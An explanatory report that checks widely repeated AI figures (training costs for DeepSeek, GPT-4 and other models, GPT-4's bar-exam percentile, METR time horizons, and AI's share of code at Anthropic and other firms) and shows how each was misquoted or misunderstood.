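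For owned chips, Cottier and colleagues charge each run for the value the hardware loses while it is in use. An Nvidia A100 chip cost $15,000 in 2020, or about $30,600 with its share of the server and network. They assume that hardware loses 28% of its value in a year, so it is worth about $22,200 after one year. With their formula, the next year's loss is 32% of that, or 82 cents per hour of use. Electricity is extra, but it is a small part of the total.

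The experiment factor is less certain. Cottier and colleagues put it between 1.2 and 4, with a median of 2.2, based on a few models whose developers had published details.

Even for the final run, their estimates for models trained on Nvidia chips could be off by a factor of three or four, so the range for GPT-4 is $12 million to $160 million. They could check only two models against developers' own accounts. Meta's logbook for OPT-175B implies a cost of $1.98 million, compared with estimates of $1.5 million from the rental method and $0.7 million from the ownership method.

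In 2024, Stanford's *AI Index* published cost estimates from the same research programme, based on rental prices. If a figure there is about twice the one in the later study, both may be for the same training run, priced in different ways.

### Where the $5.6 million came from

DeepSeek published its figure in the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (December 2024). V3 is a language model with 671 billion parameters, of which it uses 37 billion for each token. The company trained it on H800s, a version of Nvidia's H100 chip made for the Chinese market, with the same computing power but slower connections between chips.

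| Stage | Chip-hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Main training on 14.8 trillion tokens | 2,664,000 | $5.328 million |
| Training to handle longer documents | 119,000 | $0.238 million |
| Training to follow instructions and reason | 5,000 | $0.010 million |
| Total | 2,788,000 | $5.576 million |

The $2 is an assumed rental price. DeepSeek mostly runs its own data centres, so it did not pay the total to anyone. The company says the total also excludes "prior research and ablation experiments". In an ablation experiment, researchers change or remove one part of a design to test its effect. In the last stage of training, V3 learned partly from the output of an early reasoning model, and the table omits the cost of training that model.

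Many people suspected that DeepSeek had understated the chip-hours. Epoch AI checked them with public information:

1. Training takes about six operations per active parameter per token, so V3 needed 6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion = 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP.
2. At full speed, an H800 can perform about 1.5 × 10^15 FLOP a second with the low-precision numbers DeepSeek used. Over 2.664 million hours, that comes to 1.4 × 10^25 FLOP.
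3. The chips therefore achieved about 23% of their full speed.

That is unremarkable, and Epoch AI considers the reported hours "if anything high" for such a model. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) also calculated the hours, using general formulas for training, and predicted 2.5 million. It priced them at only $2.9 million because it assumed a lower cost per hour. The reported chip-hours are credible, but the dollar figure depends on the hourly price assumed.

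In one test, *DeepResearchEval* (2026) ran an automated fact-checker on a statement that training V3 took "2,788M" chip-hours and cost $5.6 million. The program correctly flagged the hours as a thousand times too high, but it wrongly labeled the $5.6 million a community estimate absent from DeepSeek's paper, when the figure is in the paper's first table.

### From one run to another model and a whole company

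The figure became famous in January 2025, when DeepSeek released R1, a model that works through problems step by step before answering, and American technology shares fell. DeepSeek had built R1 by training V3 further, and Epoch AI noticed that people often confused the two stages. Mok, in *Taking Stock of the DeepSeek Shock*, considered whether the company had really spent less than $6 million "to develop its current models". That phrase presents the computing cost of one run as the development cost of several models.

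Before DeepSeek published a cost for R1's extra training, Epoch AI estimated it at about $1 million and thought this figure equally likely to be too high or too low. In September 2025, *Nature* published *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025). Its cost table, also printed in the updated preprint *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), lists 147,000 H800 chip-hours, or $294,000 at $2 an hour. The table leaves out preparatory experiments with a smaller model on A100 chips.

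Training R1 from scratch therefore took $5.576 million + $0.294 million = $5.87 million of computing. People who gave the cost as $5.6 million were citing the figure for the base model, but they were only 5% too low. The newer figure of $294,000 was more misleading because it left out the base model. Scientific American put the cost at $300,000, about a twentieth of the full amount, in the subheading of *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*, although it explained in the article that the base model cost about another $6 million.

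A Reuters report carried by CTV News gave R1's training cost as $294,000 but its training time as "a total of 80 hours" on 512 chips, which would cost only $82,000. The 80 hours were the last stage, after 198 hours spent on an earlier version called R1-Zero.

### Did DeepSeek really spend $1.6 billion?

The best-known rebuttal was *DeepSeek Debates*, from the research firm SemiAnalysis. Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025) estimated that DeepSeek had about $1.6 billion in servers, plus $944 million in operating costs. They called the $6 million figure "wrong" and compared it to quoting one item on a bill as the whole price.

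The comparison is useful for anyone who thought $6 million had paid for the company's research. But the $1.6 billion covers about 50,000 chips that DeepSeek shares with High-Flyer, the hedge fund that created it. The two companies use them for trading, research and serving users as well as training, so that total isn't the cost of V3 either. The chip count is an estimate from a model that SemiAnalysis sells to clients.

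The chip count has also changed in the retelling. SemiAnalysis thought that only about 10,000 of the chips were H800s and another 10,000 were H100s, with many weaker H20s on order. But Mok describes a cluster of 50,000 H800s, and so do Heim and Huang, two policy researchers who wrote about DeepSeek for the newsletter ChinaTalk.

A company could own $1.6 billion of servers and still train V3 for about $5.6 million. A rough calculation shows this, though it treats all the chips as equal, which they aren't. In a year, 50,000 chips provide 438 million chip-hours, of which V3's training took 0.6%. By Cottier and colleagues' rule, $1.6 billion of new hardware would lose about $515 million of its value in that year. V3's share of that loss would be about $3.3 million, before electricity and other running costs.

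V3's full development cost lies between the two figures. Cottier and colleagues' median experiment factor of 2.2 would raise the computing cost to about $12 million. If experiments and failed runs made up 82% of that cost, as they did for Olmo 3, it would be $31 million. DeepSeek had about 150 employees, and paying all of them for a year at Cottier and colleagues' median of $330,000 would add $50 million. This gives a very rough range of $12 to $80 million for developing V3, which is 2 to 14 times the $5.6 million figure. The Decoder's *Deepseek says training its R1 model cost just $294,000* reports estimates of up to several hundred million dollars, which would have to include hardware or research that also served other models.

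### What did Altman say about GPT-4?

In April 2023, someone at an MIT event asked Altman whether GPT-4 had cost $100 million to train. He said it had cost more than that and did not elaborate, according to TechSpot's *Size doesn't matter for AI models, says OpenAI CEO Sam Altman*. The $100 million figure therefore came from the questioner, and Altman gave only a lower limit.

Later versions of the figure were sometimes lower and sometimes higher. Within days, Fortune (2023) wrote that GPT-4's training "reportedly cost $100 million", dropping the "more than" that a later Fortune article (2024) kept. The 2025 Reuters report quotes him as saying in 2023 that "foundational model training" had cost "much more" than $100 million, though this may be a different remark. *Challenges and Applications of Large Language Models* (2025) gives about $100 million as the cost of GPT-4o, a model that OpenAI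 released a year after he spoke.

Nobody can say whether Altman was right without knowing which costs he included. A figure above $100 million fits Cottier and colleagues' estimate if it includes experiments and staff. If it covers only the final run, it is more than 2.5 times their central estimate for a run on owned chips, though still within their range of error.

The cost comparison with DeepSeek has also become exaggerated with repetition. *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (2025) puts V3's cost at one-fiftieth that of comparable models. This implies that those models cost $280 million (50 × $5.6 million), seven times the central estimate for GPT-4's final run.

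### What leading models cost now

Costs have risen a lot since GPT-4. Cottier and colleagues found that the cost of the final training run for the largest models grew by a factor of 2.4 a year from 2016, with a 90% range of 2.0 to 2.9. If costs kept growing at that rate from GPT-4's $40 million in March 2023, the most expensive run would cost about $1 billion by the start of 2027.

Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025, is a partial check on the trend. Epoch AI estimates that training it took 246 million H100 hours, which comes to about $490 million at $2 an hour. The trend implies about $310 million for that date on owned chips, or roughly $620 million at rental prices. Grok 4's estimated cost is slightly below that rental figure, and the difference is well within the uncertainty of both numbers.

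Company accounts now give larger totals, but these cover more than training. Anthropic's filing for a stock-market listing shows $8.945 billion of compute and infrastructure expense in the first half of 2026, against revenue of $16.286 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026). Much of that expense presumably went on serving customers. Heim and Huang wrote in early 2025 that AI companies typically use 60 to 80% of their computing for this. If Anthropic's spending split the same way, $1.8 to $3.6 billion would remain for all its training and experiments in those six months.

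Cottier and colleagues report that in April 2024 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, expected single training runs to cost close to $1 billion that year and up to $10 billion within the next two years. According to the filing, Anthropic's entire computing expense for the first half of 2026 was less than $10 billion. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, counts roughly $800 billion in promised future spending on computing, but those promises don't show what any existing model cost.

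### Do Chinese models cost a tenth as much?

A newer claim is that leading Chinese models cost about a tenth as much to train as comparable foreign ones. Li (2026), in *China's AI models are closing the gap with overseas rivals*, attributes the claim to estimates by the bank UBS but doesn't name the models or say which costs the estimates include, so we have to leave the error ratio blank.

The reasons Li gives don't add up to a factor of ten:

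- Chinese developers use smaller models. This does save money, but a smaller model is cheaper to train in any country.
- Some Chinese models use at most about 10% of their parameters at a time, compared with 15 to 30% for some American ones. But the larger of OpenAI's open gpt-oss models uses about 4%, less than V3's 5.5%.
- Leading Chinese providers keep their chips busier. The figures Li quotes are about serving users, so they say little about training.
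- Electricity is cheaper in China. Energy made up only 2 to 6% of development costs in Cottier and colleagues' four models, so even free electricity would hardly matter.

Li also reports that Chinese companies often charge 10 to 20% of foreign prices, but prices are poor evidence of training costs. DeepSeek charged $2.20 per million tokens of R1's output when OpenAI charged $60 for o1, a model of similar ability. Epoch AI attributes most of that difference to OpenAI's profit margin.

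A fair comparison would cover the same costs, use the same price per chip-hour, and pair models of similar ability from about the same date. These choices greatly affect the comparison in the Reuters report on R1, which set $294,000 beside Altman's $100 million, a ratio of 340. Adding the cost of V3 reduces the ratio to 17. Also replacing Altman's figure with about $80 million, the estimated cost of GPT-4's final training run at rental prices, reduces it to 14, although the uncertainty in that estimate allows anything from 4 to 55.

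Most of the remaining difference is due to GPT-4 being older. OpenAI finished training it in August 2022, more than two years before DeepSeek published V3. Patel and colleagues cite estimates that the computing needed for a given ability falls by a factor of four each year, or about 24 over 2.3 years. Heim and Huang likewise conclude that DeepSeek's costs were in line with past gains in efficiency.

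The answer depends heavily on which model is chosen. The table prices each model's reported or estimated chip-hours at $2 each. The figures for gpt-oss and Apertus come from *Buy versus Build an LLM* (2026), a guide for governments.

| Model | Chip-hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss, larger version (OpenAI) | 2.1 million H100 | $4.2 million |
| V3 and R1 together (DeepSeek) | 2.9 million H800 | $5.9 million |
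| Apertus-70B (Switzerland) | about 6 million H200 | $12 million |
| Grok 4 (xAI) | about 246 million H100 | $490 million |

R1 cost 1.4 times as much to train as gpt-oss, half as much as Apertus and 1/84 as much as Grok 4. None of these models is a close match for R1. OpenAI's gpt-oss is smaller and came out about seven months later, and Grok 4 was a far larger project.

Comparisons with better-matched models suggest a real but smaller gain. Epoch AI found that Meta's Llama 3 70B, released earlier in 2024, took about twice as much computing as V3 and performed clearly worse. Patel and colleagues put the cost of training Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which DeepSeek considers comparable to V3, in the tens of millions of dollars. If that means $20 to $50 million for the final run, V3 was 4 to 9 times cheaper. Sonnet was first released six months before V3. At the pace of progress Patel and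 colleagues cite, that would account for a factor of 2, leaving a gain of about 2 to 4.5 times.

Even that may not amount to a lead over the American labs, which rarely publish how much computing they use. Epoch AI's best guess in January 2025 was that DeepSeek was about six months behind them in efficiency. Heim and Huang quote a less flattering estimate from DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, who said his side needed four times as much computing for the same result: twice as much because of its training methods, and twice as much again because it learned less from its data.

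## What do exam percentiles and time horizons say about ability?

Claims about what AI can do often compare a model with people. In 2023, the best-known claim was that OpenAI's GPT-4 had scored at the 90th percentile on the US bar exam. The best-known comparison today is the time horizon, which rates a model by the length of task it can complete, measured by how long the task takes a person. Both results depend heavily on which people the model is compared with.

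### GPT-4 and the bar exam

In March 2023 OpenAI announced that GPT-4 had scored 298 out of 400 on the Uniform Bar Exam, and put this at about the 90th percentile. Most American states then used the exam to license lawyers. Half of the score comes from multiple-choice questions and half from essays and practical writing tasks. Examiners convert raw marks to a common scale to adjust for differences in difficulty between versions of the exam. The percentile is calculated separately, as the percentage of a chosen group who scored lower.

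A score's percentile depends heavily on the comparison group. Suppose the scores in two groups follow bell curves with a standard deviation of 30 points, and the averages are 260 and 283. A score of 298 is higher than 90% of the scores in the first group but only 69% of those in the second.

The percentile OpenAI reported for GPT-4 is consistent with results from the February sittings of the Illinois bar exam. Many February candidates are retaking the exam after failing in July, and they score well below the July group. In *Re-evaluating GPT-4's bar exam performance* (2024), Eric Martínez compared GPT-4's score of 298 with the scores of other groups.

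| Comparison group | GPT-4's percentile, whole exam | Essays only |
|---|---|---|
| February candidates | about 90th | Not given |
| July candidates | below 69th | about 48th |
| First-time candidates | about 62nd | about 42nd |
| Candidates who passed | about 48th | about 15th |

Martínez reproduced the multiple-choice score but found problems in the essay grading, so the last column is less certain than the middle one.

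People repeated OpenAI's percentile accurately, so its drift ratio is 1. The error in the percentile itself is clearer as a share of candidates who beat GPT-4 than as a ratio of percentiles. OpenAI's figure implies that 10% did better, but the true share was at least 31% of July candidates and about 52% of those who passed, or 3 to 5 times the implied share.

Later models have overtaken GPT-4, so none of these percentiles shows what AI can do in law now. Time horizons also have the problem of comparison groups, because they depend on how long particular people took to complete particular tasks.

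### How METR measures a time horizon

METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI systems, introduced the time-horizon measure in March 2025. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the current method, which has four steps.

1. METR assembled 228 tasks, mainly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Of these, 66 take a person a few seconds, 157 range from about a minute to 30 hours, and 5 are research problems of eight hours or more. A computer can score them all automatically.
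2. Skilled professionals, with about five years' experience on average, attempt the tasks against the clock. METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times. For times of one hour and four hours that is two hours, while the ordinary mean is 2.5. If a task has no usable timing, METR's staff estimate one.
3. Each AI model attempts each task several times, with software tools to help it.
4. METR fits a logistic curve, an S-shaped line that shows how the model's chance of success falls as tasks get longer.

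METR set out the equation in March 2026. In a slightly simpler form, it is

chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)^β)

Here t is the time the task takes a person, h is the model's 50% horizon and β measures how steeply the curve falls. For a task exactly as long as the horizon, t ÷ h is 1 and the chance is one half. Rearranging the equation gives the horizon for any success rate p:

horizon at p = h × (1/p − 1)^(1/β)

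Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in November 2025, can serve as an example. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* lists its 50% horizon as about 4.9 hours, or 294 minutes, and its 80% horizon as 49 minutes. Together they imply a β of about 0.77. The second figure follows from the first like this:

1. 1/0.8 − 1 = 0.25.
2. 0.25 to the power of 1/0.77 is about 0.165.
3. 294 minutes × 0.165 = 49 minutes.

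Raising the required success rate from 50% to 80% cuts the horizon to a sixth of its length, and at 90% it would be about 17 minutes. The curve also predicts a 41% success rate on eight-hour tasks, so the model should still complete some tasks longer than its 50% horizon.

### Three estimates for one model

METR has revised the Opus 4.5 result twice without any change to the model.

| Estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 | 50% horizon | 95% confidence interval |
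|---|---|---|
| First estimate, late 2025 | 4 h 49 min | 1 h 49 min to 20 h 25 min |
| Larger set of tasks, January 2026 | 5 h 20 min | 2 h 50 min to 12 h 9 min |
| After the correction of March 2026 | about 4.9 h | 2.7 to 10.4 h |

In a January 2026 note for METR, one of the method's main authors wrote of the first estimate that they had no idea whether the true value was 3.5 or 6.5 hours. They also thought it made little sense to care whether a new model was 10% or 20% ahead of the previous best.

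For the second estimate, METR (2026) increased the number of tasks from 170 to 228, and the number that take people at least eight hours from 14 to 31. That narrowed the interval, but people had timed only 5 of the 31 long tasks, and the lengths of the other 26 are estimates.

The third followed from a mistake. METR's fitting program had penalised steep curves, a technique called regularisation, which made every curve a little too flat. A strong model fails few tasks, so there is little data to show where its curve drops, and a flatter curve crosses 50% at a longer task length. METR removed the penalty on 3 March 2026, which lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20% and raised 80% horizons somewhat. The forum commenter tdko reported that the 50% figure for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, fell from 14.5 hours to 12.

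The results are still sensitive to the shape of the curve. As a test, METR changed all of Opus 4.6's failures on tasks under 15 minutes into successes. Its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the change only improved its record. The added successes made the curve steeper, which also almost doubled the 80% horizon.

The choice of success rate also affects how fast progress looks. Between Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6, the 50% horizon grew 2.4-fold, from 4.9 to 12 hours, while the 80% horizon grew only 1.4-fold, from 49 to 70 minutes.

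### The newest results

By May 2026 the leading models had become too capable for METR's tasks to measure reliably. When METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview that month, it also warned that time-horizon measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), a METR update published on 20 November 2026, includes much longer tasks. Faisal (2026), relaying a report in The Information in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, writes that GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September, can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week. The success rate is presumably 50%. Faisal gives the current doubling time as roughly 3.6 months.

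The two figures are consistent with the earlier results. Seven months of growth at that rate would take the time horizon from Opus 4.6's 12 hours in February to 46 hours. At the rate METR first published, a doubling every seven months, it would reach only 24 hours.

The update also includes open-ended tasks, on which the models did worse. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) summarises two of them. In one, models designed new tests of AI, and METR's researchers scored the designs and found none useful. In the other, models did worse than people at grading philosophical arguments.

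### What a time horizon doesn't mean

A model's five-hour horizon refers to the time a person would need for a task. The most common misreading is that the model can work alone for five hours. When an AI agent succeeds at a task, it is typically several times faster than a person, partly because it can often write a program in one go.

METR's figures describe mostly software work, so a five-hour time horizon doesn't mean that the model can do anything a person can do in five hours. Ability differs greatly between fields. METR found similar horizons for mathematics but horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for computer tasks that require looking at a screen. At that ratio, 4 hours 49 minutes of software work corresponds to about 3 to 7 minutes of screen work. Marcus complained in *The latest AI scaling graph* that social media posts had extended the finding to tasks in general, which METR's paper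 had not done. METR's staff share the concern, and the journalist Derek Thompson quotes one of them, Sydney Von Arx, on people "reading too much into the graph".

An eight-hour time horizon does not mean that AI can take over an eight-hour working day. METR's tasks come with complete instructions and require no knowledge of earlier work, so METR compares its timings to how long a new employee or freelancer would take. Most jobs also involve working with other people and producing results that a program can't score.

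Several smaller mistakes concern reliability and scale:

- A 50% success rate is not dependable. AI Newspaper Today's *Claude Opus 4.6 Goes Exponential on METR Benchmark, Completing 14-Hour Human Tasks* told readers that the model can "reliably complete" such tasks. If 80% counts as reliable, the corrected horizon is 70 minutes and the article's 14.5 hours has an error ratio of about 12.
- A 50% rate doesn't mean even odds on each task. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.
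- A thousand one-hour problems don't make a 1,000-hour task, because a thousand people could do them in parallel.
- Doubling the horizon doesn't double how much work AI can take over. The remaining failures may be more complicated and take people longer to fix.

Newsroom America writes that METR's original plot showed a doubling time of four months, but the original figure was seven months, for 2019 to 2025. Four months is close to the 131 days that METR calculated in January 2026 for models released since 2023.

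### Are the human timings good enough?

Nathan Witkin argues in *Against the METR graph* that the chart is beyond repair, chiefly because of the people who provided the timings. METR recruited them mainly through its employees' professional networks. For the 97 tasks that made up most of the original set, it used 286 successful attempts, or about three per task. It paid people $50 to $100 an hour, plus bonuses for success and speed. Only the fastest person on each task received the speed bonus, so Witkin thinks most people could still earn more by working slowly.

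His best evidence is METR's test on problems in its own software. The engineers who maintained that software solved them 5 to 18 times faster than the contractors did. METR's horizons could therefore be several times too long for a company deciding whether AI can replace an experienced employee. The contractors are the right comparison for a freelancer who has never seen the project.

METR's March analysis confirms that the timings are noisy. About 80% of individual attempts fall within a factor of three of a task's estimated true length, and 80% of the staff's estimates within a factor of four. Even random errors make estimates at the top of the range too high, because the tasks that look longest are disproportionately those METR overestimated. A rough adjustment for this reduces Opus 4.6's horizon from 12 hours to 7 hours 38 minutes, although METR stresses that the size of the effect is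 very uncertain.

Other errors have the opposite effect. METR ignores attempts in which a person failed, even though a failure after six hours suggests that the task takes longer than six hours. When *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) included failures in the calculation, the horizons rose by 28 to 47%.

Witkin's third complaint is that models may have seen the answers in training. He estimates that almost two-thirds of the main group of tasks carry some risk of this. METR says only 34 of the 228 tasks in its current set have public solutions. When it excluded those tasks, most models' 50% horizons changed by no more than 5 to 10%. The exception was Opus 4.6, whose horizon fell 40% to 7 hours 11 minutes, almost entirely because it had done very well on the five research problems. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks. Leaked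 answers therefore can't explain most of the growth in horizons, but a handful of tasks can change a leading model's result by hours.

### Does the trend survive?

METR's main defence is that it set out to measure growth over years, not the exact ability of one model. If every human timing is five times too long, every horizon is too, but the doubling time stays the same. ErnestScribbler's calculations support this. A consistent error as large as the typical difference between people would raise or lower individual horizons by a factor of 2.3, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

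Witkin replies that the error may grow with the length of the task. Almost anyone can finish a one-minute task in about a minute, but a specialist may be far faster than a generalist on a long one. Suppose, for illustration, that the timings are right for one-minute tasks, ten times too long for 1,000-minute tasks, and increasingly inflated in between. A thousandfold rise in measured length would then be only a hundredfold rise in real length. Growth would still be exponential, but the doubling time would be 6.5 months instead of 4.3. ErnestScribbler also says the doubling time could change if stronger people attempted the harder tasks, a related bias that can't be tested with the public data.

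METR's own results show that the growth rate is less certain than the fact of growth.

| Period and set of tasks | Doubling time | Growth in a year |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019, old and new tasks combined | 196 days | 3.6-fold |
| Since 2023, original tasks | 165 days | 4.6-fold |
| Since 2023, new tasks | 131 days | 7-fold |
| Since 2024, new tasks | 89 days | 17-fold |

Part of the recent rapid growth in time horizons may come from the scale used to measure them. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-analysed 228 tasks and 26 models without assuming that every doubling of human time is an equal step in difficulty. Among tasks that take humans between 2 and 30 minutes, longer ones were hardly more difficult for AI. Raising a time horizon from 3 to 30 minutes was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold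 increases.

GPT-4's time horizon was about 3.5 minutes, and two years later, in February 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's was an hour. Models covered the easier part of the scale in those two years, and progress did not slow on the harder part. In the January 2026 estimates, the horizon rose from 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 320 minutes for Opus 4.5 nine months later, doubling every 3.7 months. The exact rate is uncertain, but only a very large error could account for all of this growth.

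A trend on tidy tasks may still be a poor guide to ordinary work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares extrapolations of METR's chart with data on how OpenAI and Google staff use AI. The extrapolation gives an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours for early September 2026. Naam calculates that this is 133 times OpenAI's internal estimate, which would therefore be about 12 minutes.

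However, the extrapolation looks too high. Naam bases it on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests, rather than on METR's measurements alone. METR's 80% horizon for Opus 4.6 was 70 minutes in February, and doubling every 3.6 months would bring that to about 4.5 hours by September. The gap with OpenAI's figure would then be about 22-fold instead of 133-fold. Some of the remaining gap could come from impossible requests, an objection Naam discusses. If these make up more than a fifth of the tasks employees set, no model can reach 80% at any length.

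Even so, the gap is probably real. OpenAI reports that its models do worse on tasks from employees than on METR's original ones. Epoch AI found much the same in November 2026 when it tested models on its own work. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on that work, including the two that lead the index Naam used. None met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee.

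### Old failures quoted as current limits

Sceptics can also misuse capability figures by quoting a score after newer models have passed it. In an article from around the turn of 2026, Witkin points out that no model succeeded at more than 30% of the messier half of METR's tasks, which are the ones most like real work. He argues that this should have been METR's main result. But the figure comes from METR's March 2025 paper, and time horizons had grown about sixfold by January 2026. Witkin uses it as evidence of what the benchmark shows, but gives no score for the newer models. The error ratio is blank because no newer figure covers the same half of the tasks, but 30% was almost certainly too low by the time he used it.

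Scores on fixed tests can go out of date even faster. When Epoch AI introduced FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems, in November 2024, the leading models solved under 2% of them. In September 2026 GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on the hardest version and 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a test of reasoning in unfamiliar games, according to Latent.Space's *GPT-6 Astra* (2026). A claim that 2% is still the limit of AI's mathematical ability has an error ratio of about 0.02.

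METR's result on failed test designs may also become outdated. Faisal reports that no model cleared the bar on work that requires judgement. Newsroom America adds that newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 are now "borderline above the bar" at designing tests, compared with "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. Any claim that AI cannot do this work should include the model's name and the date.

A benchmark page can understate current ability because nobody has updated it. When Metavert read METR's data on 6 October 2026, the last logged update was five months old and GPT-6 Astra had been out for a month. METR warns readers not to treat its list as a complete record of the most capable models.

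Forecasts have also been too low. In January 2026, before Opus 4.6 came out, Ajeya Cotra predicted that the longest 50% horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year. She gave a one-in-five chance that it would exceed about 40 hours, which is roughly the working week of GPT-6 Astra's time horizon. By early March she already considered her forecast much too conservative, as she describes in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026).

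In a January note, METR defended an older forecast, which extended the long-run trend to a horizon of one working month, or 167 hours, in 2030. Going from 40 hours to 167 takes only about two doublings. Models would reach 167 hours in late 2027 if each doubling took seven months, and in spring 2027 if each took 3.6 months.

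## How much of a company's work does AI do, and how often do AI projects fail?

METR's time horizon rates models on test tasks that researchers chose. Other popular figures describe what AI does inside companies. The two best known, that AI writes 90% of the code and that 95% of companies' AI projects fail, seem to contradict each other. Headlines leave out the definitions behind both. The first figure depends on whose code is measured and what counts as code, and the second depends on what counts as a project and how soon it has to pay off.

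### From a forecast to a stock-market filing

The 90% figure began as a forecast. In March 2025, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, that AI would be writing 90% of "the code" in three to six months, and perhaps essentially all of it in twelve. He did not specify whose code he meant. Fortune (2025) reported this as "all the code produced". The following January, Fortune (2026) gave the deadline as six to nine months.

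Amodei's 90% forecast was wrong if it meant all code. In January 2026, four months after the later of his two deadlines, AI was writing about 20 to 40% of the code at most businesses other than Anthropic, according to Fortune. That gives the forecast an error ratio of 2.3 to 4.5, though the ratio is probably lower now because AI's share was rising.

Applied only to Anthropic, the forecast came true late. In October 2025 several articles reported that Amodei had said AI was already writing 90% of the company's code. In *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?*, the AI safety organisation Redwood Research considered this a fair summary of his remarks but doubted that they were true. In June 2026 Anthropic reported in its essay *When AI builds itself* that Claude had written more than 80% of the code accepted into the company's shared codebase in May. The Decoder put "over 90%" in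 its headline, which is the share if throwaway scripts and experiments are included.

The securities filing followed in October 2026. Infobae reported in *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September* that the figure was a share of code contributions. By that measure, Anthropic reached 90% at most a year after Amodei's deadline. His second forecast, that AI would write essentially all code by March 2026, was wrong even at Anthropic.

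People soon misreported what each version of the figure measured. A social media post announced that 80% of Anthropic's engineers had "moved to agents". State of AI's *No, 80% of Anthropic's Engineers Haven't Moved to Agents* (2026) explained that the 80% was a share of code, not of engineers. The headline of LeMagIT's *90 % du code de Claude est désormais écrit par Claude* (2026) applied a figure about the company's code to Claude's own code. Claude works mostly through learned parameters, which nobody writes line by line.

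Other software companies define AI's share of their code differently. In October 2024 Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said that AI generated more than a quarter of the company's new code, which engineers then reviewed and accepted. Four months earlier, Google's researchers had put the share at 50%. They counted the characters that programmers accepted from AI suggestions as a share of all characters accepted or typed, and left out pasted text. Neither number is wrong, but a reader who saw only the two percentages would conclude that AI's share had halved. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, estimated in April 2025 that software had written perhaps 20 to 30% of the code in the company's repositories. Repositories also hold old code, so that share should rise more slowly than a share of new code. None of these three numbers can be compared with Anthropic's 90% to rank the companies.

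### More code, but how much more work?

The share of code written by AI is a poor measure of how much effort it saves. Suppose a team writes 1,000 lines a week by hand, then gets an AI tool that adds 9,000 lines of tests, charts and small utilities that nobody would have bothered to write before. AI now writes 90% of the code, but the engineers write as much as they always did. For this reason, Redwood Research guesses that engineers whose code is 90% AI-written are less than twice as productive, rather than ten times as productive.

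Anthropic's own numbers show how loose the connection is. The June essay reported an eightfold rise in code output. If AI wrote 80% of that code, people wrote the other 20%, or 1.6 times as much as they had before the rise. Infobae reports that daily code per engineer in the third quarter was more than 45 times the 2024 level. If AI wrote exactly 90% of it, each engineer was still writing 4.5 times as much by hand as in 2024, which is hard to believe when engineers now mostly direct and review. If the handwritten amount hadn't grown, AI's share would have to be about 98%, which is consistent with "over 90%". The output and share figures may also measure different things.

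Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, has modeled what such growth implies about the speed of research. Suppose that coding takes half of an engineer's time, and that every piece of code needs a fixed amount of the other half, for meetings, design and reading results. Even instant coding could then only double the output. An eightfold rise therefore means that engineers now spend less of that other time on each piece of code. They may be giving each piece far less thought, which would make the extra code worth less than the old code, or AI may have taken over part of the thinking, which would make its contribution larger than a coding tool's. Kwa notes that others at METR disagree with his model.

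| What is measured at Anthropic | Figure | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Claude's share of code merged | over 80% | May 2026 |
| The same, with scripts and experiments | over 90% | In the June 2026 essay |
| Claude's share of code contributions | over 90% | September 2026 |
| Share of AI research and development that Claude "led" | 26% | August 2026 |
| Speed of research compared with no AI help | less than 2 times | August 2026 |

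The last row comes from Anthropic's August risk report, as reported in Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026). Anthropic wrote that AI had made its research significantly faster, but that the company did not yet believe AI had doubled the speed.

### Did Claude lead a quarter of Anthropic's research?

The 26% is closer to a measure of decisions. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (September 2026), Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February.

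Claude can do work without leading it. If a researcher picks an experiment, plans it and has Claude write every line of code, the researcher has led that work, although all the code counts as Claude's. The 26% and 90% figures can therefore both be true. Even when Claude led the work, it didn't act alone, because people supervised the work and could still set its goals or throw out its results.

Anthropic used its own models to rate who had led each task. These models can process far more records than a human panel, but they may share blind spots with the model they are grading, and outsiders can't repeat the rating without the records. The share led by Claude also depends on whether tasks or hours are counted. If Claude leads 26 tasks that take an hour each and people lead 74 that take ten hours each, Claude has led 26% of the tasks but about 3% of the hours.

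The rise is better evidence than the level. If the same raters applied the same instructions in February and August, a consistent bias would affect both months and could hardly explain growth of more than 26-fold in six months. But the figure doesn't mean that research went 26% faster, or that Anthropic could do without a quarter of its researchers.

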